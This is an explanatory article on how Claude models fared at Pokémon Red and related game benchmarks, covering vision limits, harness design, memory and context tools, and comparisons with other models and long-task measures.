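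The second account is more convincing about Opus 4.6, because a model that describes a tile and wonders whether it is a switch must have seen it. But it may not have seen the switches reliably, and the rest of the record suggests that eyesight mattered a lot. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, far faster than Opus 4.5, and then stayed there for months. Opus 4.7, which wasn't better at everything, could see the switches even without the zoom tool that Hershey had added, and it got through. Even so, it needed nearly a day on one puzzle to realize that it should keep pushing a boulder to the left, although its notes and saved screenshots showed that the switch was there.

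The tree at Erika's gym is harder to explain by poor vision. Viewers saw Opus 4.5 walk past it while looking for an open path, then spot it minutes later on the way back, after it had given up on finding one. The tree and the model's vision were the same both times, so what Claude was looking for seems to have affected what it noticed. *On Getting Unstuck* recounts the same thing happening in the Team Rocket Hideout, where Claude badly wanted to find an elevator and announced that it had found one when it was looking at some tables.

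Poor vision therefore probably explains much of the trouble in Victory Road and some of the time in Mt. Moon, where Claude searched solid walls for exits. It explains part of the trouble in Silph Co., where Claude often failed to see the key. But the harness put a small text label on items, and Claude also passed over the key when it did notice it. Better vision would have done little about the fainting, because the harness already gave Claude its location as text and Claude misunderstood what the location meant. It might have helped Claude find Bill's house sooner, but Claude still wouldn't have known that it needed to talk to him. Better vision also wouldn't have prevented Opus 4.7's unnecessary trip for Flash, because Opus 4.7 was mistaken about what it needed.

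Reading the screen had become much less of an obstacle for Claude by the summer of 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone. The blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes the same model winning the first badge under similar conditions. The model still retested walls it should have remembered and took detours that the blogger thought a child would avoid. It recovered from these mistakes, perhaps partly because it had learned in training where the game would send it next.

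## What better memory and planning would need

When Hershey tried a new model on Pokémon, he most often changed the prompt by deleting part of it. He had filled it with warnings against the previous model's mistakes. He called these warnings band-aids and told MLOps Community that play got "way better" once he removed them. He thought a small weakness often holds a model back. A model that keeps clicking the wrong cell can't fill in a spreadsheet, but a slightly better one may be able to do the whole job.

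Hershey gave no before-and-after figures, but a later remark suggests why this could be true. At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, he said the Claude 4 models followed instructions much more precisely than earlier ones. He called this "a double-edged sword" because they would also follow a badly worded instruction. An outdated warning may therefore do more harm to a better model, which no longer makes the mistake but still obeys the warning.

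Some prompt instructions are worth keeping however good the model is, because they state facts about the harness that even a smarter model needs to know. Claude would queue up a long series of A presses to get through a conversation, intending to stop when the conversation ended. But it couldn't see the screen until after the last press, so it often started the same conversation again. Hershey had also seen it overwrite one of its Pokémon's moves this way. He therefore stated in the prompt that Claude doesn't see the screen between presses.

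Adding advice can also help when the model stays the same. *Research Notes* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet explored a forest maze more systematically because it was told to do a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before trying another. Claude came close to the exit before it lost confidence. This doesn't conflict with Hershey's lesson, which is about what to do when the model changes.

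Anthropic now gives developers similar advice in a post by its employee Lance Martin. His example is an agent built on Sonnet 4.5, which rushed to finish when its context window was nearly full, so engineers added resets that cleared the window. Opus 4.5 didn't rush, so the resets had become "dead weight". Martin thanks Hershey, among others, for discussing the subject but doesn't say which ideas came from him.

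### Thinking between tool calls

Hershey relaunched the stream at the 2025 conference with Claude Opus 4, which could use extended thinking, a longer kind of reasoning, between tool calls (requests to the harness, such as to press a button or edit a note). Hershey said earlier models wrote their whole plan in the first message, which was to enter the name Claude, give the Pokémon nicknames, and beat the game.

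That plan failed on the screen where the player enters a name. The letters form a grid, and moving left from the first column takes the cursor to the far right. An older model would decide that the game was broken. Hershey showed a passage in which the same jump puzzled Opus 4. Opus 4 reviewed the letters the cursor had visited, worked out that the cursor had wrapped around, and continued typing.

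Claude needed the same ability in Mt. Moon, where it kept fainting on purpose because it never checked its belief about where it was. But the name screen is much easier, because the surprise comes right after the button press and everything Claude needs to explain it is still in the context window. Thinking for longer doesn't help much once a summary has dropped the evidence.

Hershey said that by far the best planning he had seen from a model came after the third badge. Opus 4 found out that it had to catch ten species of Pokémon before a character would give it Flash, the move that lights up caves. It spent about 24 hours catching them without getting distracted, went back for Flash and headed straight to Rock Tunnel. Hershey estimated that the stretch took around 100 million tokens.

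This is good evidence that Opus 4 could stick to a goal for a day. It is weaker evidence of how well Claude chose its goals or how efficiently it worked, and Hershey described only one such stretch. The errand may even have been unnecessary, as Opus 4.7's later trip for Flash was, because, according to *Research Notes*, the stream already colored the squares Claude could walk on.

Hershey didn't expect better planning to take Claude much further. Opus 4 saw the screen about as well as its predecessor did, and he guessed that it would be stuck in Mt. Moon for about as long. Observers noted that Opus 4 had won the same three badges as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

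### Clearing old results and keeping files

Anthropic has since released several tools that deal with failures like the ones in Pokémon, though it doesn't credit them to Hershey in its announcements. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced context editing. When the context window is nearly full, this feature removes old tool calls and their results but keeps the rest of the conversation. In Pokémon, the results are mostly screenshots, so Claude could lose them and still have what it wrote about them, including that it had climbed a ladder and found a dead end. Hershey's 30-step summaries replaced both the screenshots and Claude's text. Context editing only delays the loss, however, because the text also accumulates.

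The same release included a memory tool that lets Claude store files outside the context window and open them when needed, so it can keep facts that summaries leave out. Hershey's knowledge base had served much the same purpose since February, but all of it was in the prompt.

Anthropic tested context editing and memory files on an internal set of search tasks with many steps. Context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and the two together improved it by 39%. The memory files therefore added about 8% to what Claude achieved with editing alone. Anthropic gave no result for the files by themselves. In a separate 100-turn web search test, editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. Search is an easier case than Pokémon because an agent can usually fetch a discarded web page again, while a player who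 forgets a tunnel has to walk back to it.

How much the files help depends on what the model writes in them. Anthropic showed a "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 wrote for itself while playing, and later compared the files of two other models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into directories and had earned three badges. But Opus 4.6 is also a better player in other ways, and a model that gets further has more worth writing down.

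Anthropic's results on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, isolate memory somewhat better. Anthropic varied how much the models could summarize. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% at every setting, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84%. In the card game Slay the Spire, Anthropic found that memory files helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8, though it didn't publish the scores.

A developer can't easily make up for a weak model by organizing its memory in advance. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) reported that models performed worse when developers prescribed which types of memory to save. Martin thinks stronger models are better at choosing lessons that will be useful later, while weaker ones record facts that matter only now. Hershey had a similar experience with the band-aids.

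### Correcting false notes

False notes do more harm in a better memory, because it preserves them more reliably. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and revises its stored notes between runs.

Martin tried dreaming on Pokémon. Claude had written a false note about a location, which made it misjudge where it was and fall through a trapdoor in all five runs that used the unrevised notes. After dreaming corrected the note, Claude avoided the trapdoor and moved on to the next part of the game. With no notes, Claude made little progress, but it didn't keep dropping back as it did with the false note.

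The five falls show how consistently one bad note can mislead Claude. We can't tell from them how often Claude writes such notes or how often dreaming catches them, because Martin played many games to find this example. He called it anecdotal and said other evaluations had also shown improvements.

Dreaming reads the record of earlier sessions as well as the notes, so it has more information than Critic Claude did and may find evidence that the notes and summaries left out. This requires the harness to keep the record. Martin described an Anthropic service, Managed Agents, that stores every event in a log and never overwrites it. Claude can fetch old events even after a summary has replaced them in its context window. But a review between runs comes too late to help a Claude that is fainting on purpose in the middle of one, unless the developer stops the game for the review.

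None of these tools shows Claude when to abandon a plan. The closest is what Anthropic calls "outcomes", in which a second copy of the model grades the work against a standard the developer wrote and sends it back until it passes. The grader has its own context window, so it doesn't share the first copy's assumptions. Anthropic says this raised success by up to ten points on its hardest internal problems. In Mt. Moon, a grader with the standard "the character is in Cerulean City" would have rejected every blackout that Claude counted as a success. Claude would then have known its plan was failing, but would still have had to think of a better one.

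### The dispute over harnesses

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical companion to Red, in May 2025. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) puts its time at 406 hours. People who followed both streams objected that Gemini had much more help than Claude. Its harness supplied a minimap, data on where the character could walk, and separate agents set up to find paths and solve boulder puzzles. Later Gemini runs had fewer of these aids. Around March 2026, Gemini finished the game with a harness that viewers considered comparable to Claude's, although Gemini could still write its own pathfinding programs.

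The extra help may not explain all of Gemini's early lead. In spring 2025 Claude was stuck because it had to cut down a tree that it couldn't tell apart from those around it. The developer behind *Research Notes* suspected that Gemini could see the tree, and that this might be the only reason it was ahead. Other viewers thought Gemini had simply memorized where the tree was.

To compare the models more fairly, the developer ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Hershey's starter code. All three got the same additions, including coordinates on the screenshot, colors for passable and impassable ground, and a critic. With this setup, the developer wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. o3 produced some of the most impressive play, despite its trouble giving up false beliefs. All three usually began by walking confidently to a bed or a plant in the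 first room and spending 50 to 70 actions looking for the stairs.

The trial was informal, and the harness couldn't be exactly the same. For instance, o3 didn't reliably read information in tool results, so the developer sent it the game state in a separate message.

In a more formal comparison, Karten and colleagues argue that when the model and the harness both differ between runs, nobody can tell which produced the result. They describe each system by its tools, its memory, how it presents the game, the feedback it gives the model, and any extra training the model has had. They then ran five models on one harness through the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always finished, but took anywhere from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. The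 harness also mattered, as frontier models lost track of their progress in software built for programming, such as Claude Code.

Sonnet 4.5 took more than three times as long on one run as on another with the same harness. When two models on the Claude stream have each played the game once, a moderate difference between them could easily be luck.

Hershey's experience with the band-aids also raises a problem for shared harnesses. If a harness corrects for a weak model's mistakes, it may hold a stronger model back, and comparing the two will understate the difference between them. One solution is to let each model build its own harness. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarizes an experiment called Continual Harness, in which an agent started from scratch and closed most of the gap with a harness that experts had built by hand. A small model, Flash-Lite, stalled below 20%, so a model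 seems to need a certain level of ability before it can improve itself this way.

### How Claude finished the game

Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May 2026. Viewers said its better vision was decisive because it got Claude past the switches in Victory Road. Claude also seemed less likely to see what it hoped to find, and it could avoid trainers who would otherwise have challenged it. After narrowly losing to its rival Blue at the end of the game, it remembered to buy healing items before trying again.

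Hershey had also changed the harness, adding a tool for saving screenshots as well as the zoom tool. Saved screenshots let Claude remember things it hadn't put into words. In Cerulean City, Claude walked past the Pokémon Center because the blue roof made it think the building was a shop. Later it checked a saved screenshot and worked out which building was probably the Pokémon Center.

By then Hershey had also removed Critic Claude, some hints about reading the screen and much of the general advice in the prompt. He had relaxed limits on memory files and button presses meant to prevent mistakes. These changes fit his lesson about deleting band-aids, but they don't test it. A test would require running an older model on the new harness or Opus 4.7 on the old one.

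The looser limit on button presses makes Opus 4.7's step count hard to compare with earlier ones. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses per turn in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, so a model pressing one button at a time would need more than three times as many steps for the same movements. Rankings can also change depending on whether runs are measured in steps or time. In a competition that Karten and colleagues ran, the team that finished the course in the fewest steps came fifth by time.

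### Later runs

Karten and colleagues found in March 2026 that frontier models made essentially no progress in Pokémon without an elaborate harness. That was out of date by June, because Fable 5 had beaten FireRed without maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Anthropic didn't publish the number of steps or attempts, or say what the harness contained.

The blogger who repeated the opening of that run infers that Anthropic's harness kept some form of summaries and notes. The blogger's own harness had little beyond summaries, notes and a tool for pressing buttons, and Fable 5 used it to win the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40. It seems that builders could remove the aids for seeing and navigating while the model still needed help remembering.

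*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the trouble with steps by counting frames, the individual images a game displays. With the same harness for each model, Claude Opus 5 won the first badge of Pokémon Blue in 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time. GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435.

The second part of their experiment reveals more about planning. They gave models the full list of button presses from Opus 5's run and 200 rounds in which to make it faster. Every model still finished at nearly four times the record, almost exactly matching Opus 5's original time. Forgetting the route can't explain this, because the models had all of it in writing. But the task was also awkward because, after each edit, a model learned little more than whether the new version reached the goal and how long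 it took. A person practicing the same route would watch the screen and see where they lost time.

### Long tasks outside the game

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Martin showed Claude's horizon rising from one hour for 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. He put the strongest recent models, including OpenAI's, at 12 hours or more.

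A person needs about 25 hours to play through Pokémon, but a model with a 25-hour horizon might still finish it less than half the time. METR's tasks are mostly software work, which developers train models to do and which a model can carry out in text, whereas Pokémon tests how well a model sees and navigates.

METR gives a model many separate tasks, so a model that fails one can still do well on the rest. In Pokémon, Claude can't skip an obstacle, though it can keep trying for weeks, as Opus 4.5 did in Silph Co. Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour METR horizon but still spent months in Victory Road.
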